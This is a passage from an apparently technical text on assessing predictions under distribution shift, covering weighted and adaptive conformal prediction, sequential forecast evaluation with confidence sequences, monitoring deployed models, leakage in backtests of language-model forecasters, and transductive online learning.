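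Even the second bound can be too pessimistic, because it depends on the largest weight, B. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. Its members have a weight of 21, and everyone else has a weight of about 1. A bound based on B treats the calibration sample as if it were 21 times smaller, although the shift affects only about 1% of the target. An earlier method by Park and others keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/B, so it discards about 95% of the cases in this example.

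With 95% coverage, misses make up only 5% of the target. In the worst case, these are the 5% of cases with the largest weights. Pournaderi therefore replaces B with the average weight of those cases, which is 5.2 in this example. The effective number of calibration cases is then about a fifth of the actual number instead of a twenty-first.

He also proves a lower limit. For a large enough calibration sample, no rule that sets a single threshold can keep the error in coverage below the order of

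√(E_S[w²] · α(1 − α) / n)

for every distribution of scores. The average squared weight, E_S[w²], is the same quantity that determines the effective sample size in importance weighting. In the example it is only 1.2. With 2,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation of the weighted threshold's coverage is about 0.5 points if misses are unrelated to the weights, and about 1.1 points if the whole subgroup is among the misses. The largest weight alone would suggest 2.2 points.

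*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) also shows that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases, if and only if the average squared weight is finite, even if the weights have no upper limit. If the average is infinite, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−(1 − 1/p)), where p is a number between 1 and 2 that describes how quickly very large weights become rare. For p = 1.5, halving the error can take eight times as many calibration cases instead of four.

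Reducing the inputs to fewer dimensions may avoid some of this loss. Suppose an input has two features, only the first affects the outcome, and only the second shifts. Weighting on both features could reduce the effective sample size to almost nothing, but calibrating on the first feature alone needs no weights. Pournaderi (2026) studies this approach in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. In a simulation with 500 calibration cases and an average squared weight of about 500, 37.8% of the ordinary weighted prediction sets were unbounded. Reducing the inputs to one dimension lowered this to 8.0%, with an average coverage of 92.3% for a target of 90%.

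Discarding a feature that matters can turn covariate shift into conditional shift. If the firm ignores whether a new party is standing, all its weights become 1 and its threshold falls back to 8, even though elections with a new party have larger errors and will be more common. Coverage falls by at most the average change between source and target in the distribution of the outcome given the remaining features. Estimating that change directly requires target outcomes.

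### Estimated weights

The exact guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues requires the true weights, up to a constant factor. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, bound what happens when an analyst estimates them on separate data. With high probability, the miss rate of their weighted threshold is at most

α + Δ_w Δ_s + Δ_shift + sampling error.

Here Δ_w is the average absolute error of the weights, and Δ_s is half the range over which the probability of a miss varies between inputs. If Δ_w is 0.2 and the probability of a miss is between 5% and 15% for every input, the product adds 1 point to the miss rate. If the probability varies from 0% to 60%, the product adds 6 points. Inaccurate weights therefore raise the miss rate only slightly when the sets are already wider for harder cases. The sampling error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the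 effective sample size.

The remaining term, Δ_shift, is the effect of conditional shift. It is zero under covariate shift, but Lou and Luo point out that its size can't be estimated from unlabelled target inputs. Estimating accuracy without labels has the same problem.

Analysts often fit the weights on inputs that include the calibration cases. In a study of estimated weights, Pournaderi shows that this can make coverage less variable than the true weights would. If a calibration sample contains too many hard questions, weights fitted on it partly correct for the excess, while the true weights don't. This large-sample result assumes that the weights follow a model with a fixed number of parameters.

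Laghuvarapu and colleagues derive a bound for weights from kernel mean matching. The bound is the remaining mismatch between weighted source inputs and target inputs, plus a term of about 6.2/√(effective sample size) at 95% confidence. It is loose because the second term falls below 10 points only when the effective sample size reaches about 3,900. In their experiments on predicting molecular properties, the method reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

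### The smallest valid sets

Coverage holds even with a poor model, but small sets require a good one. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) derives the score that gives the smallest sets on average when the weights are known. This score is 1/f(y|x), where f(y|x) is the probability density of outcome y given input x, so the sets include the outcomes with the highest density first. Randomising whether to include outcomes at the threshold makes the coverage exactly 1 − α.

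This is optimal among all rules that are valid for every weighted-exchangeable distribution, whatever the size of the calibration sample. The weights affect the threshold but not the order in which outcomes enter the set. If an election is likely to end in either a landslide or a narrow defeat, the smallest set may be two separate intervals.

In practice, an analyst has to learn f. A wrong estimate still gives exact coverage if it comes from separate data and the weights are correct, but the sets become larger. Suppose the outcomes have a bounded range and the true density is never below c. Then the expected size of the sets exceeds the minimum by at most e/c, where e is the estimate's total absolute error, averaged over the target inputs. Calibration therefore can't replace learning an accurate f for those inputs if the firm wants informative sets.

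### Coverage when the shift is unknown

Density-ratio weights assume covariate shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much coverage a user can lose when the data may have changed in any way. Their weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst fixes them in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The loss of coverage is at most

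Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes if case i and the new case swap places. The measure is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases in time order, and the distance between the distributions of two cases j steps apart is at most 0.0001j. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 10 percentage points. Weighting a case j steps back by 0.99^j lowers the bound to about 2 points, but it also reduces the effective sample size to about 200, which makes the threshold less precise.

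If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the fixed weights don't reduce coverage. Weights from an incorrect density ratio have no such guarantee. But fixed weights can't correct a large known shift, so neither method replaces the other. For example, if a new central bank governor has made all past cases equally unlike the new ones, no choice of fixed weights lowers the bound much.

The distances dᵢ are usually unknown, so anyone who relies on the bound assumes that the weighted distances are small. Barber and colleagues prove a sharper version that uses only the distribution of the scores, which changes less if the drift is in features the model ignores. In their test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long period, while the version with fixed weights stayed close to it. (*Adaptive conformal inference* instead adjusts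 the target level as outcomes arrive.)

### Measured coverage

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. In most datasets, the soft shift made high or low values of a physical variable more common in the target, such as high temperatures at a power plant. The hard shift usually put the target outside the source's range, as with concrete older than any in the training data. In two datasets, the source and target inputs overlapped but their relation to the outcome changed, because of a new kind of engine fault in one and an air-quality sensor's first winter in the other.

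Without shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. Lawal and colleagues could not detect a consistent ranking among these methods. Settings that improved the intervals on source data also helped under soft shift, but the improvement was almost unrelated to performance under hard shift (rank correlation 0.04).

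Averages also hid failures. Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the mean. Some intervals reached full coverage under hard shift only because they were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, kept coverage near 95% on the cases for which it gave a finite interval. Under hard shift, however, its intervals were unbounded in 85% of cases on average, and in 98% where the target lay outside the source's range. Of the few concrete samples for which it gave a finite interval, it covered only 67%. Exact weights gave unbounded intervals as often as estimated ones, so the main cause was the small effective sample size.

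Small datasets make this problem worse. For a dataset on the water resistance of yachts, the conformal methods had only about 31 calibration cases under hard shift. If those cases have an average weight of 1, a 95% interval is unbounded for any new case with a weight above about 1.6.

### Selecting predictions to rely on

Instead of using a set for every scan, the hospital might prefer to accept the model's diagnosis for some scans and send the rest to a radiologist. If it accepts every scan whose 90% set contains a single diagnosis, more than 10% of the accepted diagnoses may be wrong. For example, if half of the sets contain one diagnosis, and the 10% of sets that miss the true diagnosis are all in that half, 20% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) adjusts the sets to limit the expected share of misses among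 selected cases.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, proposed a way to select cases whose unknown outcome exceeds a chosen value, such as chemical compounds active enough to be worth testing. The method controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of wrong choices among those selected, where the share counts as zero if nothing is selected. For the hospital, the outcome is whether the model's diagnosis is correct.

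Suppose the radiologists have again labelled 999 of the 10,000 scans at random. For each unlabelled scan, the hospital counts the labelled scans that the model got wrong with at least the same confidence, adds 1 and divides by 1,000. The result is the scan's *conformal p-value*. If the model is wrong about the scan, a p-value of at most t means that the scan is among the t × 1,000 most confident mistakes in the set containing it and the 999 labelled scans. These 1,000 scans are exchangeable, so there is a probability of at most t that the model is wrong about the scan and the p-value is at most t.

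The hospital then applies the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a standard method for choosing among many p-values. Here, it amounts to finding the lowest confidence cutoff for which the estimated share of mistakes is at most the chosen limit. With N unlabelled scans and n labelled ones, the estimated number of mistakes above a cutoff is

N · (1 + labelled mistakes above the cutoff) / (n + 1).

For a limit of 10%, the figures might be:

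| Confidence cutoff | Labelled mistakes above it | Unlabelled scans above it | Estimated mistakes | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 39 | 4,500 | 360 | 8.0% |
| 0.87 | 53 | 4,950 | 486 | 9.8% |
| 0.85 | 59 | 5,200 | 540 | 10.4% |

If 0.87 is the lowest cutoff that meets the limit, the hospital accepts 4,950 diagnoses. The p-values are not independent because they all use the same labelled scans, but Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate still stays below the limit. The guarantee also holds if the model's confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, but the hospital can then accept few diagnoses or none.

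The limit applies on average over the possible choices of labelled scans, so the share of mistakes among these particular 4,950 could be above 10%. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) describes this kind of control as useful for exploratory work such as drug discovery. For risk-sensitive uses such as diagnosing disease, it suggests a stricter rule that limits the probability of even one wrong selection. Both rules rely on exchangeability. If the 999 labelled scans came from another hospital where the model makes fewer confident mistakes, the estimated shares would be too low and the hospital would accept too many wrong diagnoses.

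## Assessing forecasts made one after another

Exchangeability is hard to defend when cases arrive in time order and the world keeps changing. Suppose the firm in the running example now answers one question a day instead of filing its forecasts in one batch. It learns each outcome before answering the next question, and it can retrain its model at any time. Each forecast can depend on every earlier outcome, and the questions in June may be nothing like those in January. The firm can still separate skill from luck in the forecasts it has issued, without assuming anything about how the world changes.

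### The prequential principle

*Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) introduced the *prequential* approach, whose name combines "predictive" and "sequential". An analyst using it judges a forecasting method by the forecasts it issues one at a time, each before its outcome is known. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states the underlying principle that a measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes observed.

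Some reasonable-looking measures violate this principle. Suppose two forecasters predict each month whether the central bank will cut its rate. Both say 50% for January, the bank cuts, and both say 80% for February. If the bank had not cut in January, the first would have said 20% for February and the second would still have said 80%. At the start of January, the first forecaster's probability of a February cut was therefore 50% and the second's was 80%. A measure that compared outcomes with those earlier probabilities would rate the two differently, although they issued identical forecasts. The average Brier loss gives them the same score.

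Dawid and Vovk also describe a stronger principle about the probability statements an analyst attaches to such a measure. If the forecaster and the world follow the same joint distribution, those statements should hold, at least in the long run, whatever that distribution is. The analyst sees only one sequence of forecasts and outcomes, far too little to work out the whole distribution.

### A bound that allows any drift

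Let Hₜ be everything that has happened before outcome t, including forecast t. Let ℓₜ be the observed loss, which lies between 0 and 1, and let μₜ = E[ℓₜ | Hₜ] be its expected value given Hₜ. The difference dₜ = ℓₜ − μₜ then has an expected value of zero given Hₜ. These differences form a *martingale difference* sequence, and their running total is a *martingale*. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, base their theory of forecast evaluation on this property.

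The proof of Hoeffding's inequality for a random audit used the independence of the draws to split one expectation into a product. Here the draws are not independent, but we can remove one factor at a time, starting with the last:

E[exp(λ(d₁ + … + d_T))] = E[exp(λ(d₁ + … + d_{T−1})) · E[exp(λd_T) | H_T]].

Given H_T, the difference d_T has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so the inner expectation is at most exp(λ²/8). Repeating this step T times gives exp(Tλ²/8), the same quantity as before, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ,

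|average of ℓₜ − average of μₜ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2T)).

For 500 forecasts at 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.061. It holds even if the world isn't stationary, because the proof never compares μₜ on different days. Suppose the expected loss is 0.15 for the first 250 questions, then rises to 0.35 for the other 250 because a new central bank governor takes office. The average expected loss is 0.25, and the observed average will probably be within 0.061 of that.

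The bound is often wider than necessary. For a forecast p of an event with true probability r, the Brier loss differs from its expected value by (1 − 2p)(y − r), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Luck therefore doesn't affect the score of a 50% forecast, which is 0.25 either way. Lai and colleagues show that the average difference is approximately normal for large T, under a condition on its variance. If the firm only forecasts 20% or 80%, their approach gives a 95% interval with a half-width of at most 0.026 for 500 forecasts, although the 95% coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large T.

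### Past forecasts and the next one

The formula looks the same as the one for a random audit, but it bounds a different quantity. After 500 days, the firm knows the exact average loss of its 500 forecasts, but not how much of that loss was bad luck. The effect of luck is the difference between this observed average and the average expected loss, with each forecast's expected loss taken just before its outcome. By the bound, this difference is probably at most 0.061.

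What counts as luck depends on the information in Hₜ. If the governor decides the night before the announcement and Hₜ includes that decision, the outcome is already certain, so μₜ equals ℓₜ and the bound is trivially true. The bound is informative about skill only when Hₜ leaves the outcomes uncertain. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) explicitly allows for outcomes that are fixed in advance.

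The bound implies nothing about forecast 501. Two worlds could agree on everything for the first 500 days and differ on day 501, when the firm forecasts 90% for an event whose true probability is 90% in one world and 10% in the other. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 in the first world and 0.73 in the second, and the firm cannot determine from the first 500 days which world it is in.

Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describes the basic idea as assessing future performance by means of past performance. This step needs an assumption that the bound doesn't. One possibility is that the expected loss changes by at most η from one forecast to the next. The average expected loss over the last m forecasts is then within η(m + 1)/2 of the next one, so the total error is at most

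√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) + η(m + 1)/2.

With η = 0.001, using all 500 forecasts gives an error of about 0.31. Using roughly the last 120 gives the lowest error, about 0.18, because adding older forecasts increases the error from drift by more than it reduces the error from chance. The firm has to justify its value of η from knowledge of the subject, because slow change in the past doesn't rule out sudden change in the future.

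### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is easier than measuring the skill of one. The expected Brier loss of a forecast p is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The second term is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event, which is the same for both forecasters. It cancels when we subtract one loss from the other, so the expected difference is (p − r)² − (q − r)². The average difference in Brier loss therefore estimates which forecaster was closer to the true probabilities, even though we never learn those probabilities.

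Luck also matters less when two sets of forecasts are compared. On each question, the observed difference in score deviates from its expected value by 2(q − p)(y − r), where p and q are the two forecasts, y is the outcome and r is its true probability. This deviation is small when the forecasts are close. If they typically differ by 0.1, the method of Lai and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of at most about 0.009 after 500 questions.

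Comparisons based on only a few forecasts are still unreliable. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts of the Washington Nationals' chances in each of the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the team won. The average Brier loss was 0.302 for the website FiveThirtyEight and 0.295 for Las Vegas betting odds. An imaginary fan who always gave the Nationals at least a 60% chance did better, with a loss of 0.274, and answering 50% every time would have reduced the loss to 0.25.

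The intervals of Lai and colleagues are valid at one sample size chosen in advance, but people following a contest tend to check the scores daily and stop when the result seems clear. If an analyst calculates an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, at least one interval misses the true value about 19% of the time, and if the analyst keeps checking indefinitely, one is certain to miss it eventually.

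A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each step, that all contain their true values at once with probability at least 95%. The construction relies on a gambling argument. A gambler who starts with £1, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching £k. This bound, called *Ville's inequality*, holds however long the game lasts. Dawid and Vovk had suggested judging a forecaster by whether such a gambler could get rich by betting at the forecaster's odds.

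To apply the inequality here, we can treat exp(λ(d₁ + … + dₜ) − λ²t/8) as the gambler's fortune. By the calculation above, its expected value never rises from one step to the next. Averaging over many values of λ, with weights from a normal distribution, gives a confidence sequence for one forecaster's average expected loss, with half-width

(1/T) √((T/4 + ρ) ln((T/4 + ρ)/(δ²ρ))).

The analyst has to choose ρ in advance, and each choice makes the sequence narrowest, relative to the ordinary bound, around a particular sample size. For ρ = 15.6, that is about 500 forecasts:

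| Forecasts so far | Bound for one look chosen in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.168 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

Allowing for daily checks therefore widens the interval by only about 12% at 500 forecasts. Choe and Ramdas also derive a version that adapts to the observed variance and is often much narrower. They applied it to 25,165 major-league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, it showed that the Las Vegas odds had been better on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

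That result compares forecasters on average, whereas an earlier method by Henzi and Ziegel tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A powerful test would correctly reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, but a reader could easily mistake the rejection for a recommendation of that forecaster.

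### Monitoring for a harmful rise in loss

A firm that relies on a model may want an alarm when its performance deteriorates. Many tests for distribution shift react to any change in the data, even one that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the loss itself instead:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound for the risk on the source distribution, using labelled cases kept out of training.
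2. Choose a tolerance, the rise in risk that the firm is willing to accept.
3. After each new outcome, update a lower confidence sequence for the average risk on the target cases so far.
4. Raise the alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the average risk never rises by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two confidence statements is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most the sum of the two statements' error rates, however long the monitoring lasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the target cases are independent but allow each to come from a different distribution. Labels can arrive late or in batches, and the firm doesn't need one for every case.

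Suppose the model had an average loss of 0.19 on 5,000 independent past questions, and the firm accepts a rise of 0.05. With an error rate of 5% for each confidence statement, the alarm threshold is 0.19 + 0.017 + 0.05, or about 0.257. If the average loss is 0.35 from the first day, the confidence sequence in the table above triggers the alarm after about 275 outcomes.

The delay is much longer if the bad outcomes start later. After 1,000 outcomes with an average loss of 0.19, the good results hold down the running average, so it takes about 1,600 bad outcomes to trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step, so that one of them begins close to the change. A false alarm will then eventually occur, so the firm has to control the average wait until the first one instead of the probability that one ever occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence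 sequences* (2023) applies another method, with an expected delay that is shorter when the loss rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also aims to shorten the delay while limiting false alarms.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Outcomes that arrive over time can also correct prediction sets. Weighted conformal prediction requires knowledge of how the inputs have shifted, and it fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that instead widens the sets after a miss and narrows them after a success.

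Let α be the intended miss rate, such as 10%. At step t, the method includes every outcome whose score is at most the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the calibration scores, where αₜ is an adjustable level. Let errₜ be 1 if the set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 0.1, a miss then lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

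The long-run miss rate follows from simple algebra. If αₜ falls below 0, the method includes every possible outcome, so it can't miss and the level rises. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. No step is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(Tα − (err₁ + … + err_T)).

Dividing by γT and using the limits on α_{T+1} gives

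|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound involves no probability. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the set.

With α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which is 36 percentage points for 500 steps and 1.8 points for 10,000. This bound covers missing too rarely as well as too often, and the limit on missing too often is much tighter. Since α_{T+1} can't fall below −γ, the miss rate exceeds α by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 21/T. Over 500 steps, the sets therefore miss at most 14.2% of the time.

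However, useless sets can also achieve the right long-run coverage, as with the method mentioned earlier that returns all outcomes 90% of the time and none otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference can behave similarly. Suppose each new score is larger than all the earlier ones, so every bounded set misses. The level starts at 0.1 and falls below zero after 23 misses. The method soon settles into a cycle of nine unbounded sets followed by one miss. The miss rate approaches 10%, but no set is ever both bounded and correct. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

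Gibbs and Candès show in theory that if the shift is small and the prediction method has a certain simple form, coverage is approximately right at most individual steps, not only in the long run. They also tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard financial model refitted to the latest five years of data. They measured coverage over two-year windows to reveal long runs of misses that an overall average could hide. They plotted four stocks, chosen because ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed on them. For these stocks, the coverage of the adaptive intervals varied no more than it would if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time. The ordinary intervals failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

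A user can also check the size of the sets without waiting for outcomes. In the cycle above, the firm would soon notice that nine sets in ten were unbounded. The coverage guarantee is best seen as a safeguard for a predictor that is already useful, since the update can't add information the predictor lacks.

A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below zero, which produces an unbounded set. In Gibbs and Candès's theory, the best γ grows with the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves, and the user doesn't know that speed in advance.

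### Backtesting language models

All these guarantees require forecasts made before their outcomes, a condition Dawid calls "no peeping". Waiting for outcomes can take months, so developers often *backtest* a language model instead. They give it only information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since.

A model may already have access to the outcomes it is asked to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the information supplied to a model from leaks through its weights, which cleaning the test data can't remove. If a model's average loss is 0.20 on questions whose outcomes it hasn't seen, and it has memorised the outcomes of a quarter of the test questions, its measured loss falls to about 0.15. Adding more such questions would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

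A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff, so that date is not a safe boundary for test questions. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking it for the date on which the American and Chinese presidents had met that year. It answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that it may have guessed, because newspapers had in October discussed a possible visit. They recommend testing on events after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

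Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Even if the pages are old, their ranking seems to reflect what people found important after the pandemic began, so a filter that removes pages with later facts would not catch the leak. A simple keyword search or an older search model over a dated archive would avoid this problem, though it may find less useful material.

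A short series can make it impossible to detect a leak from accuracy alone. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines models that read past central-bank statements to help predict inflation. One of its tests compares versions of a model with different training cutoffs to see whether they are more accurate on outcomes that their training data could have included. Within a single year, there were too few mixed outcomes to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters.

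The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model with no information about later events. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Given that the test takes place in 2025 and uses only resolved questions, a model can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

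Live tests have a related problem if the firm scores questions as they resolve. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions about whether something will happen by the end of December. Each event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 150 questions have resolved, all of them yes.

| Forecast for every question | Average Brier loss in June | Average Brier loss at the end of the year |
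|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

The June scores rank the forecasters the wrong way round. The martingale argument fails because the outcome of a question determines whether the June average includes it. Scoring all the questions together at the deadline removes the problem.

Developers who write questions from old news reports introduce another form of selection, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly. They also estimated that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they called this judgement subjective. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

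Correlated questions make a test less informative. The bound of 0.061 for 500 forecasts holds only if each outcome arrives before the next forecast. If ten successive events each settle 50 questions at once, the firm has to treat each group's average loss as a single observation, so T = 10 and the bound is 0.43. Overlapping forecasts also widen the bound. If the firm makes a 30-day forecast every day, it can split the forecasts into 30 series so that, within each series, every outcome arrives before the next forecast. Combining the series gives a bound √30 times as wide, or about 0.33 for 500 forecasts.

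Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and has a Brier loss of 0.25. Another forecaster treats one candidate's victory as certain and has a loss of 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. This gambler's expected loss is 0.5, twice as high, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If many models with different biases are tested, the winner will probably be one that was overconfident in the right direction. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that a single election can affect only one period.

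## Predicting only for inputs known in advance

Predicting well on a known list of inputs is an intermediate task between grading finished predictions and learning a predictor for every possible input. Researchers call this *transductive* learning. Vladimir Vapnik, who developed much of statistical learning theory, argued that someone who needs answers only for certain inputs should not first solve the more general problem of finding a rule for all inputs.

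The simplest gain is needing fewer labels. In the earlier example, learning the usual answers for all 1,000 question categories took about 11,000 labels. If next year's questions come from only 50 of those categories, and the firm can choose which past questions to look up, about 550 labels are enough.

The gain disappears if the list covers every category. The firm then knows how many questions each category contains, but it still has to learn every usual answer. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary learning from random examples. In some of the hardest cases, the learner already knows the distribution of inputs, so more unlabelled inputs can't help.

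### Knowing the questions before the answers

Knowing the inputs in advance can help much more when an opponent chooses the cases. In *online learning*, the learner predicts one answer at a time, sees the true answer after each prediction, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The opponent may choose any answers that some rule in a given class fits perfectly.

Suppose the class consists of the rules "answer yes if the market price is above t". The opponent starts with a question priced at 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the true answer is yes, t must be below 0.5, so the opponent next asks about a price of 0.25. If the true answer is no, the opponent asks about 0.75. Some threshold always fits the answers so far, so the opponent can make the learner wrong in every round.

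Now suppose the learner sees all 10,000 prices before the first prediction. The thresholds can produce only 10,001 different lists of answers. The learner predicts the answer that most of the remaining lists give for the current price, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. After 13 mistakes only one list is left, so the learner makes no further mistakes.

This *halving* strategy works for any class of finite VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 10, the earlier limit of about e⁷⁹ lists means the learner makes at most 114 mistakes. The strategy needs no past questions and no assumption about how next year's questions arise, but the learner must see each outcome before making the next prediction.

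It also needs a rule that is right about every question, which is unrealistic for forecasting. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) reports a bound for classes without a perfect rule. If the best threshold gets 3,000 of the 10,000 questions wrong, the bound implies that a learner who randomises can expect to make on the order of 200 more mistakes than the threshold does.

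The smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee in the standard game equals the *Littlestone dimension* of the class, as Nick Littlestone proved in 1987. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) defines it using a tree of questions in which the next question depends on the last answer. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path of answers fits some rule in the class. The thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

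Hanneke, Moran and Shafer prove in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) that with n inputs known in advance, the number of mistakes can grow in only three ways. It equals n if the VC dimension is infinite, stays below a constant if the Littlestone dimension is finite, and grows like log n otherwise, as with the thresholds.

The learner can make even fewer mistakes by choosing the order of the questions. With thresholds, it can start at the lowest price and answer no until it is wrong, then answer yes to the rest, making only one mistake. For rules that answer yes on up to j separate intervals, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* reports a best possible bound of 2j mistakes.

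### How far the number of mistakes can fall

When a class has finite Littlestone dimension D, knowing the inputs in advance never increases the number of mistakes above D, and for some classes it doesn't reduce the number below D. If a class can label D inputs in every possible way, an opponent who lists those inputs in advance can still make the learner wrong on each one.

Chase and colleagues settled a 30-year-old question about how much knowing the inputs can reduce mistakes. For every class, the learner must still make at least on the order of √D mistakes, and for some classes it can achieve this bound. When D is 10,000, knowing the inputs might therefore cut the mistakes from 10,000 to the order of 100 at best. The best earlier results had placed the minimum between about log D and two thirds of D.

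Their lower bound relies on an opponent who forces a mistake only when each answer is consistent with a reasonable share of the remaining rules, and otherwise gives the majority's answer. Forcing a mistake when nearly all the rules agree would eliminate nearly all of them, leaving few with which to force later mistakes.

Chase and colleagues show that √D is achievable by constructing a class based on an idea from coding. The number 53 is 110101 in binary. If someone guesses those six digits one at a time, an opponent can make every guess wrong. The same number can be written as 64 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. Someone who always guesses 0 then makes only one mistake and still learns which number it is.

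Each rule in the class has D inputs on which its answers follow no pattern, like the digits of an arbitrary binary number. On all other inputs the rule nearly always answers no, and the rare yes answers help to identify the rule. A learner who knows the inputs in advance can get most of the information from these easy cases.

The exceptions must be neither too common nor too rare. If each occurs with probability 2⁻ᵏ, a rough calculation by Chase and colleagues suggests that the opponent can force about D/k mistakes in one way and k/2 in another. With D = 10,000, the opponent can force about 1,000 mistakes when k = 10 and about 500 when k = 1,000, but only about 100 when k = √D = 100. The construction needs around 2^D inputs, and nobody yet knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve the bound.

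The benefit comes from the learner seeing the inputs in advance. If the opponent fixes every input at the start but reveals them one at a time, a deterministic learner can still make D mistakes.

### Abstaining on some of the inputs

In December, the firm has no target outcomes to learn from, which makes learning impossible in general. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) get around this by letting the learner abstain on some inputs, which is known as *selective classification*. They assume that one rule, from a class of limited VC dimension, gives the correct answer to every source and target case, but the two input distributions may differ in any way.

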